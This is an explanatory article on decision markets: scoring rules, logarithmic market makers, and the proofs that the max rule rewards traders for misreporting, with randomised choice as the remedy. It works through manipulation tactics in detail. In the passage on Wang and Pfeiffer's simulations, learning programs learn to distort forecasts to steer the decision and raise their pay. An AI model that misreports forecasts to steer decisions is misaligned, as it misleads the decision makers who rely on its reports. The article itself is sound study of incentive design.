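# Decision markets: traders' incentives, manipulation, and AI systems with a stake in the outcome

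## How a decision market works and how its traders are paid

A decision market is a set of betting markets whose prices forecast the results of each of several possible actions and are used to choose among them. The idea grew out of prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay according to a future event. When a contract that pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise trades at 70 cents, observers read the price as a 70% chance. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, and anyone who thinks it is lower, by selling. A person making a decision needs one such forecast for each action, although only one of the actions will happen.

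*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a project manager who must hire one of two developers, A or B, and wants the one more likely to finish on time. The manager opens two conditional markets, in which bets stand only if a stated condition occurs. In the first, traders bet on whether A will finish on time if hired. In the second, they bet on whether B will finish on time if hired.

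Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that both markets open at 50%. A trader who has worked with A raises A's price to 70%. A second trader raises B's price to 60%. A third thinks the first went too far and brings A's price down to 65%, and trading closes there. The manager now applies a decision rule, a function that turns the final prices into a choice (or into a probability for each action). The most obvious one is the max rule, which always takes the action with the highest forecast chance of success, so the manager hires A. Nobody will ever learn whether B would have finished on time, so the manager voids the bets in B's market, cancelling and refunding them. Once A's deadline has passed, the manager pays the traders in A's market according to what happened. Under a formula explained below, with one point of score worth $100, the payments are these:

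| Trade | If A finishes on time | If A is late |
|---|---|---|
| First trader, A from 50% to 70% | +$32.00 | −$48.00 |
| Second trader, B from 50% to 60% | refund | refund |
| Third trader, A from 70% to 65% | −$6.50 | +$13.50 |
| Traders together | +$25.50 | −$34.50 |

The manager, as the market's sponsor, pays the $25.50 or collects the $34.50.

### Hanson's proposal and its uses

The economist Robin Hanson described bets of this kind in the 1990s. Hanson, in *Policy Markets*, a short page from April 1996, considers bets on whether the United States would go to war, with one set called off if Bill Clinton lost the coming election and another called off if Clinton won. The gap between the two prices would estimate whether war was more or less likely under Clinton. The same page gives a way to do without refunds. Let one asset pay $1 if the manager hires A and A finishes on time, and let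 another pay $1 if the manager hires A, whatever happens next. If traders swap one unit of the first for 0.65 units of the second, they are putting the chance of punctual work, given that A gets the job, at 65%. If the manager hires B, both assets are worthless and the swap has cost neither side anything. (The 65% describes the cases in which the manager does hire A, which can differ from the effect of hiring A.)

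*Decision Markets* (Hanson, 1999) proposed such markets as a rival to the policy-advice industry, which Hanson thought rewarded its members only weakly for being right. His slides pair choices with measurable outcomes: school vouchers with test scores, health care regulation with lifespan, and the choice of chief executive with a company's stock price. A board could compare the stock price traders expect if it keeps the chief executive with the price they expect if it does not.

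In *Futarchy*, Hanson extends the scheme to a whole government, in which citizens would "vote on values, but bet on beliefs." Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and oversee how it is measured afterward. Speculators would place some bets on that measure conditional on a proposed policy passing, and others conditional on it failing. The proposal would become law when market estimates clearly indicated that it would raise expected welfare. Hanson starts with gross domestic product as the measure and suggests that legislators could add health, leisure, inequality and the environment. As evidence, he cites racetrack odds that improve on experts' predictions, orange juice futures that improve on government weather forecasts, and betting markets that beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. These are good forecasting results, but racetrack bettors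 do not choose the winner, and the record contains little about markets whose prices decide the question being bet on.

Some such markets now exist, mostly in organisations that run on blockchains. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* describes the version run by MetaDAO, which decides proposals for groups that share a treasury. A trader deposits money, receives both "pass" and "fail" tokens, and trades whichever seems mispriced. If one kind's average price over the voting period is at least 3% above the other's, that side wins, and only its tokens can be exchanged for money. MetaDAO's software implements the design Hanson described in 1996. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, from October 2026, estimates that decision markets govern $50.5 million across 22 such organisations.

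Another blockchain network, Optimism, tested the method against a committee. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, play-money markets that closed in June 2025 picked five projects for grants of 100,000 of the network's tokens each, while a grants council picked five of its own. The aim was to increase the value of the assets deposited on the network. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* found that after about three months the markets' picks had grown more than the council's. It also found that the projects' earlier trends seemed to explain the grants' apparent effect on growth, and it warned that the sample was too small for firm causal claims. *AI Safety Research Futarchy* applies the max rule to AI safety research. It invites bets on how well each of several proposed projects would turn out if selected, and its organisers undertake to run the projects with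 the best forecasts.

### Paying one forecaster

The table of payments above came from a scoring rule, a formula that pays a forecaster according to the forecast and the observed outcome. The choice of formula matters because some formulas reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a sponsor paid forecasters in proportion to the probability they had put on whatever happened. If a forecaster believes that A has a 70% chance of finishing on time and reports a probability p, their expected payment is proportional to 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. This is largest at p = 1, so the forecaster would expect to earn the most by claiming to be certain that A will finish on time.

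A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the highest expected payment, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one. Strictness excludes rules that don't reward accuracy. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a flat payment of $5 for any forecast, which is proper because no other report earns more than an honest one, but gives the forecaster no reason to be accurate. These definitions assume that the forecaster is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average amount of money they can expect.

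The best-known strictly proper rule is the quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. If the forecast is p, a list of probabilities for the possible outcomes, and the outcome is w, then

S(p, w) = 2p(w) − (the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in p).

With two outcomes, a forecaster who reports 70% for "on time" scores 2(0.7) − (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.82 if A is on time, and 2(0.3) − 0.58 = 0.02 if A is late. To see why honesty pays, let q be the chance that the forecaster really believes in and p the chance reported. Weighting the two possible scores by q and 1 − q and collecting terms gives an expected score of

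q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)².

The report p appears only in the last term, a penalty that is zero when p = q and grows with the square of the distance between them. If q = 0.7, a trader who honestly reports 70% earns 0.58 on average. Reporting either 90% or 50% earns an average of 0.50, and reporting 100% earns an average of 0.40.

The quadratic rule is one of many strictly proper rules. Chen and colleagues' 2014 article restates a theorem of Gneiting and Raftery that every such rule comes from a strictly convex function g, whose graph curves upward like a bowl. Each report corresponds to a line that touches the bowl at that report, and the forecaster's expected score is the height of that line at the forecaster's true belief. The line lies below the bowl everywhere except where it touches, so the forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting that belief. For the quadratic rule, g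 is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is where the term q² + (1 − q)² comes from.

### Paying many traders

A scoring rule works for one expert, but a sponsor who scored twenty experts separately would pay twenty times and still have to reconcile twenty forecasts. An ordinary market produces a single price, but it can fail to draw out what traders know. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) gives the example of one person who knows something about an event when everyone else knows that they themselves know nothing about it. Nobody will bet against that person, so no trade occurs and the information stays private.

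Hanson's solution is the market scoring rule. The market has a current forecast, which anyone may replace. Each trader receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. In the hiring example, the opening forecast of 50% scores 0.50 if A is on time. The first trader's 70% scores 0.82 and earns 0.32, the $32 in the table. The third trader's 65% scores 0.755 and loses 0.065.

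Honest reporting is still a trader's best strategy, as it was for the single expert. The trader cannot change the previous forecast, so subtracting its score does not affect which report is best. Under the quadratic rule with two outcomes, a trader who believes the chance is q and finds the market at r expects to gain 2(q − r)² by moving it to q. The first trader, if sincere, expected to gain 2(0.2)² = 0.08, or $8, and risked losing $48. Hanson therefore has traders deposit enough in advance to cover their largest possible loss.

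Each trader in effect pays the previous trader's score and receives their own, so the intermediate scores cancel and the sponsor owes the score of the last forecast minus the score of the first. A thousand traders therefore cost the sponsor no more than one trader who makes the same overall correction. This payment is a subsidy that gives informed people a reason to trade even when nobody else wants to bet against them.

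Most markets of this type use the logarithmic rule, under which the score is a constant plus b times the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A trader who raises that probability from 50% to 70% therefore earns b × log(0.7/0.5). Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, show how to run the same rule as a shop that sells contracts, which is easier for traders to use. Let each outcome have a contract that pays $1 if the outcome occurs, and let n₁, n₂ and so on be the numbers of contracts sold so far. The shop keeps a running total

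C = b log(e^(n₁/b) + e^(n₂/b) + …)

and charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase raises C. The current price of the first contract is e^(n₁/b) divided by the sum inside the logarithm, so the prices always add up to $1 and each price reads directly as a probability.

With the liquidity parameter b set at $100 and two outcomes at 50% each, a trader must buy about 85 contracts to lift "on time" to 70%. They cost about $51 in total, because the price rises during the purchase. If A finishes on time, the contracts pay about $85, a profit of $34. If A is late, the trader loses the $51. With b = $10, the same move takes about eight and a half contracts and $5, so a trader with very little money could move the price a lot. With b = $1,000, it takes about 850 contracts, and a well-informed trader with a small budget could hardly move the price. Chen and Pennock call setting b more art than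 science. They report a variant by Othman and colleagues in which b grows with the volume of trade, but prices can add up to more than $1.

The parameter b also limits how much the sponsor can lose. The sponsor's loss equals the traders' combined profit, which is b times the logarithm of the ratio of the true outcome's final probability to its opening probability. Since the final probability cannot exceed 1, the sponsor of a market that opens with m equally likely outcomes can lose at most b log m, or about $69 with two outcomes and b = $100. If a decision market voids every market but one, the sponsor pays out only on that one, so the limit applies once, however many actions there were.

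A sponsor with an opinion may prefer a different opening price. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that opening at one's own beliefs minimises the expected cost, which is then at most b times the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of those beliefs. With b = $100, a sponsor who is 90% sure of an outcome and opens the market at 90% expects to pay at most about $33. But the worst-case cost rises to about $230, because traders may push the price all the way to the outcome the sponsor thought unlikely.

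Hanson's 2007 paper also proves that the logarithmic rule has a property that suits conditional forecasts. If one logarithmic market covers every combination of action and outcome, a bet on whether A will be on time, given that the manager hires A, doesn't change the market's estimate of whether the manager will hire A. With three or more possible combinations, only the logarithmic rule has this property. Under any other rule, a trader who bet on A's punctuality would also shift the forecast of the hiring decision, perhaps without knowing anything about that decision.

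### What the incentive covers

Market scoring rules are myopically incentive compatible, meaning that honest reporting maximises a trader's expected payment for the present forecast, leaving aside any later trades. *Evidence Markets* (2026) goes further and treats truthful reporting as a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever other traders do. That is right for a trader who reports only once, but a trader who can return may do better by bluffing, which means moving the price the wrong way and correcting it after others have followed.

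Under the quadratic rule, a bluffer's extra profit comes from traders who are misled by the bluff. Suppose a trader believes that A has a 70% chance of being on time and finds the market at 50%. Moving the price straight to 70% has an expected profit of $8. The trader instead pushes the price down to 30%, which on its own has an expected loss of $24. If nobody reacts, correcting the price to 70% has an expected profit of $32, so the two moves together also earn $8. But if a second trader takes the fall in price for news and lowers it further, to 20%, the correction earns $50 and the bluffer's total is $26. By the bluffer's estimate, the second trader has lost $18, which equals the bluffer's extra gain. The risk is that someone better informed moves the price back to 70% first, leaving the bluffer with an expected loss of $24.

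So bluffing needs an audience that learns from prices and can be misled by them, and it fails against traders who know better. Chen and colleagues' 2011 work on decision markets cites results showing that, under certain conditions, prediction markets with only the myopic guarantee still end up with all the traders' information in the price. <br>

The guarantee also assumes that traders gain or lose only through the market's payments. A trader with an outside stake, meaning anything else gained or lost from the decision or the outcome, may have reason to accept a loss in the market. Chen and colleagues set such stakes aside in their analysis. The argument for honesty also relies on the forecast being scored whatever its content. In a decision market, the final prices determine which forecasts are scored and which bets are void. Under the max rule, that is enough to make lying profitable even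 for a trader who has no outside stake and trades only once.

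## Why traders misreport when the highest price decides

Under the max rule, a trader earns money only by improving the forecast for the action that the decision maker takes, because bets on the other actions are void. A trader who can correct one action's forecast by a lot and another's by a little therefore wants the decision maker to take the first action, even if it is worse. Since the final prices determine the choice, the trader may be able to get that action chosen by misreporting.

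In their 2011 work on the hiring problem, Chen and colleagues suppose that the market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader believes the true chances are 70% and 80%. If the trader honestly raises A to 70%, the manager hires B and the trader earns nothing for correcting A's price. If the trader also pushes B below 70%, the manager hires A. At $100 per point of quadratic score, the trader then expects to earn $2, and the manager has hired the developer who is less likely to finish on time.

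The usual argument for honesty assumes that a trader cannot influence the old forecast's score, which the market subtracts from the trader's own. That assumption fails here because a decision market has an old forecast for every action. A trader who can steer the choice of action also picks which old forecast the manager will use for the comparison, and earns more by picking a bad one.

The trader in this example doesn't care who gets the job. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes the manipulator in such markets as neutral and fully informed. Monroe and Waggoner (2024) find in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* that the incentives can go wrong even when traders have no preference among the options.

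### Solar or wind

Chen and colleagues (2014) describe a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader before the market closes agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

If this trader honestly lowers solar to 1/3, the company invests in wind. The trader has saved the company from a mistake and earns nothing, because wind's forecast has not changed. Suppose the trader instead lowers solar to 1/3 and also reports that wind has no chance of making a profit. Now the company invests in solar and scores the trader on solar alone:

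| | Solar makes a profit | Solar makes a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the trader's forecast (1/3) | 1/9 | 7/9 |
| Score of the forecast it replaced (2/3) | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Trader's payment | −2/3 | +2/3 |

The trader is paid if the project makes a loss, which the trader thinks is twice as likely as a profit, so the expected payment is (1/3)(−2/3) + (2/3)(2/3) = 2/9, or about $22 at $100 per point. The trader has led the company to choose a project that the trader expects to fail, and the company's chance of making a profit has fallen from 40% to 33%.

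The lie about wind was bigger than it had to be, since any report below 1/3 would have worked. The trader could also leave wind's price alone and lower solar's only part of the way to the truth, to just above 2/5, and solar would still have the highest price. The trader would then expect slightly less reward, about 0.213 points instead of 0.222. The first lie leaves wind's price too low, while the second leaves solar's too high, and this difference matters a great deal if anyone else is still trading.

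### Raising a price and lowering one

Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, gave the first formal analysis of these incentives. One of their examples has two actions priced at 0.8 and 0.2, whose true chances of success are 0.8 and 0.75. Pricing is linear, meaning that each contract bought raises the price by the same amount. (The quadratic rule prices contracts this way when a sponsor runs it as a shop.)

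In the hiring example, the market correctly prices A at 80 cents but prices B at 20 cents when B is worth 75. The shop sells 100 contracts as a price climbs from 0 to $1. An honest trader would raise B to 75 cents, but the manager would still hire A and refund the bets on B. A trader seeking profit therefore keeps buying until B's price is just above 80 cents. This takes 60 contracts at an average price of 50 cents, or $30. The manager then hires B, and the contracts are worth an average of 75 cents each, or $45. The trader's expected profit is $15, which is Othman and Sandholm's figure of 0.15 multiplied by 100.

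The trader could also get B the job by lowering A's price. The table compares the possible moves, assuming that the trader and everyone who trades later know the true chances.

| Trader's move | Expected profit if trading ends there | What a later trader earns by undoing the lie | First trader's expected result if someone undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: B to 75 cents | $0 | – | – |
| Lower A to just under 75 cents and raise B to 75 | $15.13 | 12.5 cents | −12.5 cents |
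| Raise B to just above 80 cents | $15.00 | nothing | $0 |

If nobody trades afterward, lowering A is slightly more profitable. But it leaves A's contracts on sale at 75 cents when they are worth 80. A later trader who buys until the price is back at 80 cents also gets A hired, so the manager doesn't refund those purchases and the later trader keeps the profit. The first trader's bets on B are then void, and the first trader loses money on the A contracts sold.

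Raising B's price leaves later traders no such bargain. A trader who knows that B's contracts are worth only 75 cents would like to sell them at 80. But selling takes B's price below A's, so the manager hires A and refunds the sale. Nobody earns anything by correcting only B's price, and if somebody corrects it anyway, the manipulator gets a refund too.

A later trader could make a small profit by lowering both prices, B to 75 cents and A to just below that. B would still get the job, and the trader would expect to make 12.5 cents by selling B's contracts for slightly more than they are worth. This doesn't help the manager, and it leaves A's contracts too cheap, so only someone sure of trading last could count on the profit.

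### Why no pricing rule removes the incentive

Othman and Sandholm's Theorem 8 generalises the example. Under the max rule, every market scoring rule has some prices and beliefs at which a trader gains by exaggerating a worse action's chance of success.

Traders can profit from misreporting because prices rise as they buy. Suppose A's price is right and B's is too low. A trader who buys B's contracts until their price is just above A's pays less than A's price on average. If B's true chance lies between that average and A's price, B is the worse action, yet its contracts are worth more than the trader paid for them. An honest trader would have earned nothing, because A's price needed no correction. Every strictly proper rule leaves a gap between the average price and the final price, and a trader whose belief about B falls in that gap does better by lying.

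The theorem does not imply that every trader will lie. Traders whose largest correction concerns the best action want that action chosen, as the manager does. In Chen and colleagues' hiring example, A's price is 60 cents, B's is 80 cents, and the trader's belief about A is 70%. Under linear pricing, raising A's price above B's would earn the trader nothing, because they would pay an average of 70 cents for contracts worth 70. The only profitable lie in that case is the riskier one of lowering B's price.

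Chen and colleagues (2011) extended the impossibility to every decision rule without full support, meaning any rule that can give some action zero probability. Othman and Sandholm did find a payment rule for a single expert, who has no earlier forecast to beat, under which the decision maker always takes the action the expert thinks best. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) places their results in a wider family of problems in which one forecast is both scored and used to make a decision. Another example is a forecasting contest with a single prize, where contestants make their forecasts more extreme to win.

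Pricing rules differ in how much harm a manipulator can do by raising a price. Under linear pricing, a trader who raises a price pays an average of the old price and the new one for each share. If A has an 80% chance of success and B's price starts at zero, the trader pays an average of 40 cents a share to lift B's price above A's. The lie is therefore profitable only if B is at least half as likely to succeed as A.

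Othman and Sandholm found that logarithmic pricing has no such limit. A trader who raises a price from near zero buys a great many contracts at very low prices, which brings down the average. Raising a price to 80 cents costs about 27 cents per contract from a starting price of 1 cent, and about 15 cents from a hundredth of a cent. The average keeps falling toward zero as the starting price does. So if an action's price is close to zero, a trader who thinks the action is very unlikely to succeed, but less unlikely than the price implies, can profit by getting it chosen over one that would probably work.

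Othman and Sandholm therefore constructed pricing rules that limit the harm. A designer can vary the number of contracts for sale at each price. If the shop sells few contracts at low prices and many at high ones, the average price stays closer to the final price, and fewer lies are profitable. Suppose the number of contracts sold for each cent of price movement is proportional to the price. Lifting B from zero to 80 cents then costs an average of 53 cents per contract instead of 40, so the lie pays only if B is at least two-thirds as likely to succeed as A. If the number is proportional to the square of the price, the threshold is three-quarters.

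The gap never closes completely, and narrowing it makes the market worse at collecting some kinds of information. A person who learns that an unpopular action has a 10% chance of success, when its market price implies 5%, would earn very little by trading on the news. These rules also don't help against false low prices. A trader who is sure of trading last can push A's price down as far as necessary under any pricing rule, because the manager will refund the bets on A.

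### Two designs without refunds

Refunds cause this problem, but Othman and Sandholm examined two designs without them and found that both fail.

The joint elicitation market uses the pair of assets from Hanson's 1996 page, "A hired" and "A hired and on time", and a similar pair for B. Dividing the price of the second asset by the price of the first gives the developer's chance of being on time if hired. Hanson's traders swapped one asset for the other, but traders in the joint market pay cash, so every trade is partly a bet on the manager's decision.

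The last trader can win that bet by determining the decision. Suppose "A hired" trades at 90 cents and "A hired and on time" at 72 cents, which puts A's chance of finishing on time at 80%. "B hired" trades at 10 cents and "B hired and on time" at 5 cents, which puts B's chance at 50%. The last trader sells "A hired and on time" until its price falls to 9 cents. A's chance now appears to be 10%, so the manager hires B. The contracts the trader sold will pay nothing, and the trader keeps the proceeds. Before the close, the trader can also buy a few "B hired" contracts for little more than 10 cents each, knowing that each will pay $1.

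The trader here needs to know nothing about either developer, whereas manipulators in an ordinary decision market profit from something they know about one of the actions. In *A Simple Decision Market Model*, Grainger, Sun and colleagues describe the same weakness, in which a trader who knows exactly when the final round will come can profit by buying into any action.

Grainger and colleagues nevertheless build a joint market that always selects the best action and can pay its traders without waiting for a long project to finish. They avoid the last-round problem by assuming that traders are rational, risk-neutral and myopic, which they compare to studying gravity without air resistance. In their model, a myopic trader bids what he or she expects a contract to be worth. Myopia usually means only that a trader ignores later trades, and a trader who was myopic in that sense would still exploit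 the joint market when trading last. Their result therefore depends on traders who pass up an easy profit.

The other design uses a single contract that pays $1 if the project finishes on time, whatever the manager does. The manager uses the contract's price to decide what to do. Othman and Sandholm concluded that nobody would trade in such a market.

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a project finishes on time trades at 70 cents, and everyone knows that the manager will add staff if the price falls below 50 cents, which would almost certainly get the project finished on time. A trader learns that the project is in serious trouble. The trader would normally sell, but a sale large enough to reveal the trouble would push the price below 50 cents and prompt the manager to add staff. The project would then almost certainly finish on time, and the trader would owe $1 on each contract sold for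 70 cents or less. Buying is no better, because if the price stays high, the manager does nothing and the project is probably late. The trader therefore stays out of the market, and the manager never learns about the problem.

### When others can still trade

The lie about wind in the solar and wind example works only because the trader who tells it trades last. If another trader came afterward and also believed that wind had a 2/5 chance, they could raise wind's price from zero to 2/5 and expect to earn 0.32 points, or $32. The company would then invest in wind, and the first trader would expect to lose the same $32. The further a liar pushes a price below the truth, the more the next trader earns by correcting it.

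A trader who raises a price is much safer than one who lowers a price. Later traders who share the manipulator's beliefs gain nothing by correcting the raised price alone. If later traders have fresh news that lifts another action into the lead, the manipulator's bets are void and the manipulator loses nothing. The assumption that the manipulator trades last therefore matters much less for raising a price than for lowering one. Averaging prices over a period, as MetaDAO does, removes most of the value of a trade in the final seconds, but it should do less against a price that is too high from early on and that nobody profits by correcting.

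These arguments assume that later traders know the true chances. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated a market in which each trader has different information. A decision maker chose between two urns and wanted a "red" urn, in which two-thirds of the balls are red, rather than a "blue" one, in which one-third are. The traders were simple learning programs. Each drew a ball from one of the urns and revised the forecasts for both. Over many rounds, each adjusted how it forecast to earn a higher logarithmic score.

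When one program traded alone under the max rule, it usually learned to report honestly, although lying would have earned more. In some runs, a program that had drawn a red ball learned to report honestly on that urn and understate the other's chances, so that the decision maker would choose the urn the program had drawn from. No program learned to do this after drawing a blue ball. A blue ball is bad news about its urn, so a program would have to understate the other urn's chances much more to change the choice, and a lie too small to change the choice loses money. Wang and Pfeiffer conclude that their learning method, which improves by small steps, has difficulty finding such strategies. The programs' honesty is therefore weak evidence that traders who can work out the profitable lie in advance would be honest.

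When three programs traded in turn, the first learned to overstate the chances of both urns. The other two lowered the forecasts, which ended up about as accurate as in a market where the decision maker took the lower-rated urn 10% of the time. But the first program earned much more than the others, whereas all three earned about the same in the market with some random choice.

The first program's exaggeration makes sense because the decision maker scores its forecast for an urn only after choosing that urn. The decision maker usually chooses an urn when the later programs have also drawn encouraging balls, so a forecast that is too high on average can be about right in the cases that affect the program's score.

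Experiments with people also suggest that traders manipulate less when they aren't alone in the market. In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) found some manipulation by people who traded alone and none when there was a second trader, even though traders could still have profited by lying.

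## Random choice as the remedy, and its cost

Under the max rule, a trader can profit by steering the choice. Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a decision maker can remove that profit by choosing the action at random and dividing each trader's payment by the probability of the action drawn. A bet on an unlikely action then pays more if that action is drawn. The decision rule must have full support, which means it gives every action a probability above zero whatever the forecasts. Under these conditions, honest reporting maximises a trader's expected payment for the present forecast. Without full support, no payment formula can guarantee this.

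### Why every action needs a chance

Suppose that, at some set of final prices, the company choosing between solar and wind would choose wind with probability zero. Two traders agree that solar has a 1/3 chance of making a profit, but one thinks wind has a 2/5 chance and the other thinks it has a 3/5 chance.

If trading ends at those prices, the company will choose solar, so the two traders' payments depend only on how solar turns out. They agree about that, so they expect the same payment for any given report, and a report that is best for one is also best for the other. But in a strictly proper market, the only best report about wind would be 2/5 for one trader and 3/5 for the other. The market is therefore not strictly proper. This argument does not depend on the payment formula, so no other formula would make the market strictly proper.

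This proof requires honesty to be the best strategy whatever the final prices are. That demanding standard can be relaxed slightly for a single expert, whose own forecast determines the choice. Chen and colleagues showed in 2014 that a decision maker can then rule out an action after certain forecasts. However, each of these forecasts has others arbitrarily close to it that leave every action some chance of being chosen, and Chen and colleagues doubt that the exception has much practical use.

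Uncertainty among the forecasters can also replace random choice. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) considers people who report at the same time, without seeing one another's reports. None of them knows which option will rank highest, so each sees some chance of any option being chosen, and under certain technical conditions the decision maker can follow a fixed rule. A decision market lacks this advantage because its prices are public, and the last trader can see which action ranks highest.

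### Dividing the payment by the probability

Let d be the probability with which the company takes an action, and let the improvement be the new forecast's score minus the old one's. If the company takes the action, it pays the trader the improvement divided by d. The trader's expected payment from that action's forecast is then

d × (expected improvement ÷ d) = expected improvement.

The probability of each action cancels out of the trader's expected earnings. The trader expects to earn the total improvement in all the forecasts, as if the company were going to take every action and score every forecast. Changing how likely each action is doesn't change this total, so the trader can raise it only by making each forecast as accurate as possible, as in an ordinary prediction market.

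Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If the assistant usually picks the same questions, students will neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and giving more weight to the questions less likely to be picked. A student's expected grade is then the same as if the assistant had graded the whole exam.

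In the earlier solar and wind example, the last trader put solar's chance at 1/3 instead of 2/3, agreed with wind's price of 2/5, and profited by claiming wind had no chance. Suppose the company now chooses the favourite 90% of the time and the other project 10%.

If the trader is honest, wind is the favourite and the company takes solar 10% of the time. Correcting solar's forecast is worth 2/9 of a point on average. The company multiplies this by ten, so the trader expects to gain 0.1 × 10 × 2/9 = 2/9. If the trader lies about wind, solar becomes the favourite and the company takes it 90% of the time, so the correction is still worth 0.9 × (2/9 ÷ 0.9) = 2/9. But the company takes wind the other 10% of the time and scores the false forecast. The lie lowers that forecast's score by 0.32 points on average, which the company also multiplies by ten, so the lie reduces the trader's expected payment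 by 0.1 × 10 × 0.32 = 0.32.

| Trader's expected payment, in points | Honest report | Lie that wind has no chance |
|---|---|---|
| Max rule | 0 | 0.222 |
| Favourite taken 90% of the time, payments not divided | 0.022 | 0.168 |
| Favourite taken 90% of the time, payments divided by the probability | 0.222 | −0.098 |

The middle row shows that a small chance of random choice does little by itself. Without the division, the liar still earns more than seven times as much as the honest trader. A more careful liar who put wind just below 1/3 would earn even more, about 0.199 points.

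Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, give an example in which random choice fails even though the prices start out correct, at 80% and 70% for two actions' chances of success. The decision maker takes each action with a probability proportional to its price, and pays traders by a formula that would give a single expert reason to report honestly. The next trader agrees with the prices and should leave them alone, but earns the most on average by moving both to 75%. Equal prices make the decision maker take the weaker action more often, which lowers the old forecast's average score by 0.01 points. The new forecast's average score falls by only 0.005 points, and the trader keeps the difference. Nobody then has a reason to move the prices back, although they no longer show which action is better.

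That formula scores each forecast using the probabilities that the forecast itself would have produced. Chen and Kash left open whether any form of random choice could give traders good incentives. Later the same year, Chen and colleagues published a solution that scores the old and new forecasts with the probabilities that the decision maker actually uses. Traders don't need to know these probabilities in advance. The decision maker can choose them after seeing the final prices, as long as traders trust that none will be zero.

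### What the decision maker pays

With random choice, the decision maker sometimes takes an action that the market rates as inferior, and may even take the worst one available. The average loss depends on how much the actions differ in their chances of success. If the company always chose wind, it would have a 40% chance of making a profit. Choosing solar 10% of the time lowers this to about 39.3%, a small loss compared with the trader's lie under the max rule, which lowered it to 33%. If solar had no chance of making a profit, the same rule would lower the company's chance to 36%. The loss also rises with the number of actions. A manager with 20 candidates who gives each of the other 19 a 1% chance hires the favourite only 81% of the time.

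Making the inferior actions less likely reduces this loss but raises the payments. At a probability of 5%, the decision maker multiplies payments by 20, and at 1% by 100. With one point worth $100, the honest trader in the solar and wind example wins or loses $667 if the company takes solar at a probability of 10%, and $6,667 at 1%. The expected payment is about $22 in both cases. Traders must also deposit more. Nobody knows the final probabilities until trading closes, so deposits have to cover a loss at the lowest probability the rule permits.

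The sponsor faces the same problem. The $69 limit on its loss in the earlier logarithmic market rises to $1,386 if it takes an action that had a 5% chance of being chosen, and to $6,931 if the chance was 1%. Chen and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss has no upper limit if the decision rule lets any action's probability get arbitrarily close to zero. Such large losses are rare, and the average cost does not grow in this way. On average, the sponsor pays for the improvement in every action's forecast, however it sets the probabilities.

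Chen and colleagues therefore give a rule for choosing probabilities that fit a budget. For each action, the sponsor works out the most it could owe traders before dividing by the action's probability. Dividing that amount by the budget gives the lowest probability that keeps the payment within budget. The sponsor gives each action its minimum probability and adds the remaining probability to the favourite.

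In the hiring example from the start, both developers opened at 50%, and A closed at 65% and B at 60%. Before dividing by the probability of selection, the manager could owe at most $25.50 on A and $18 on B. With a budget of $200, the minimum probabilities are 12.75% for A and 9% for B. The manager gives the remaining 78.25% to A, raising A's chance of getting the job to 91%. If the draw selects B and B finishes on time, the manager owes $18 ÷ 0.09 = $200, the whole budget.

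A budget of $1,000 would let the manager lower B's chance to 1.8%. With $40, the minimum probabilities would add up to more than 100%, so no rule would fit the budget. Under the quadratic rule, the manager can owe at most $50 on any forecast that opened at 50%, so a budget of $100 is always enough for two developers. (If B's forecast had not moved at all, the formula would set B's minimum at zero, and the manager would have to add a little to keep full support.)

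*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) cites these drawbacks as a reason to look for payment schemes that don't need random choice.

### Will traders believe in the draw?

Once trading has closed, the manager has the forecasts and no longer needs the traders' honesty, so hiring the favourite is the best choice, whatever the manager promised. Chen and colleagues write that risking hiring the slower developer "is simply not credible behavior". They think decision markets will probably need a more credible design to be used in practice.

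A little doubt about whether the company will respect the draw restores the incentive to lie. Suppose the company promises a 90% chance for the favourite and a 10% chance for the other project, but traders suspect that it will ignore the draw, take the favourite and still divide payments by 0.9. If it does, an honest trader in the solar and wind example earns nothing, while a trader who put wind just below 1/3 earns about 0.247 points. Lying therefore has the higher expected payoff unless the chance that the company will respect the draw is at least 97%.

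Traders cannot easily tell from the company's record whether it is keeping its promise to choose at random. A decision maker who gives the other actions a combined 5% chance each time has about a 36% chance of choosing the favourite 20 times in a row. A public lottery would let traders see the draw, but they would also need assurance that the decision maker will act on the result. The promise is easiest to believe when the inferior action does little harm, as when a laboratory runs one unpromising experiment among many.

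Even if traders fully trust the random draw, those who dislike risk may still have a reason to lie. Dividing rewards by the probability of the chosen action cancels out that probability when rewards are averaged, so it protects against lying only if traders care solely about their average reward. The 2014 article calls this assumption arguably reasonable when rewards are fairly small, but dividing by a small probability makes them large.

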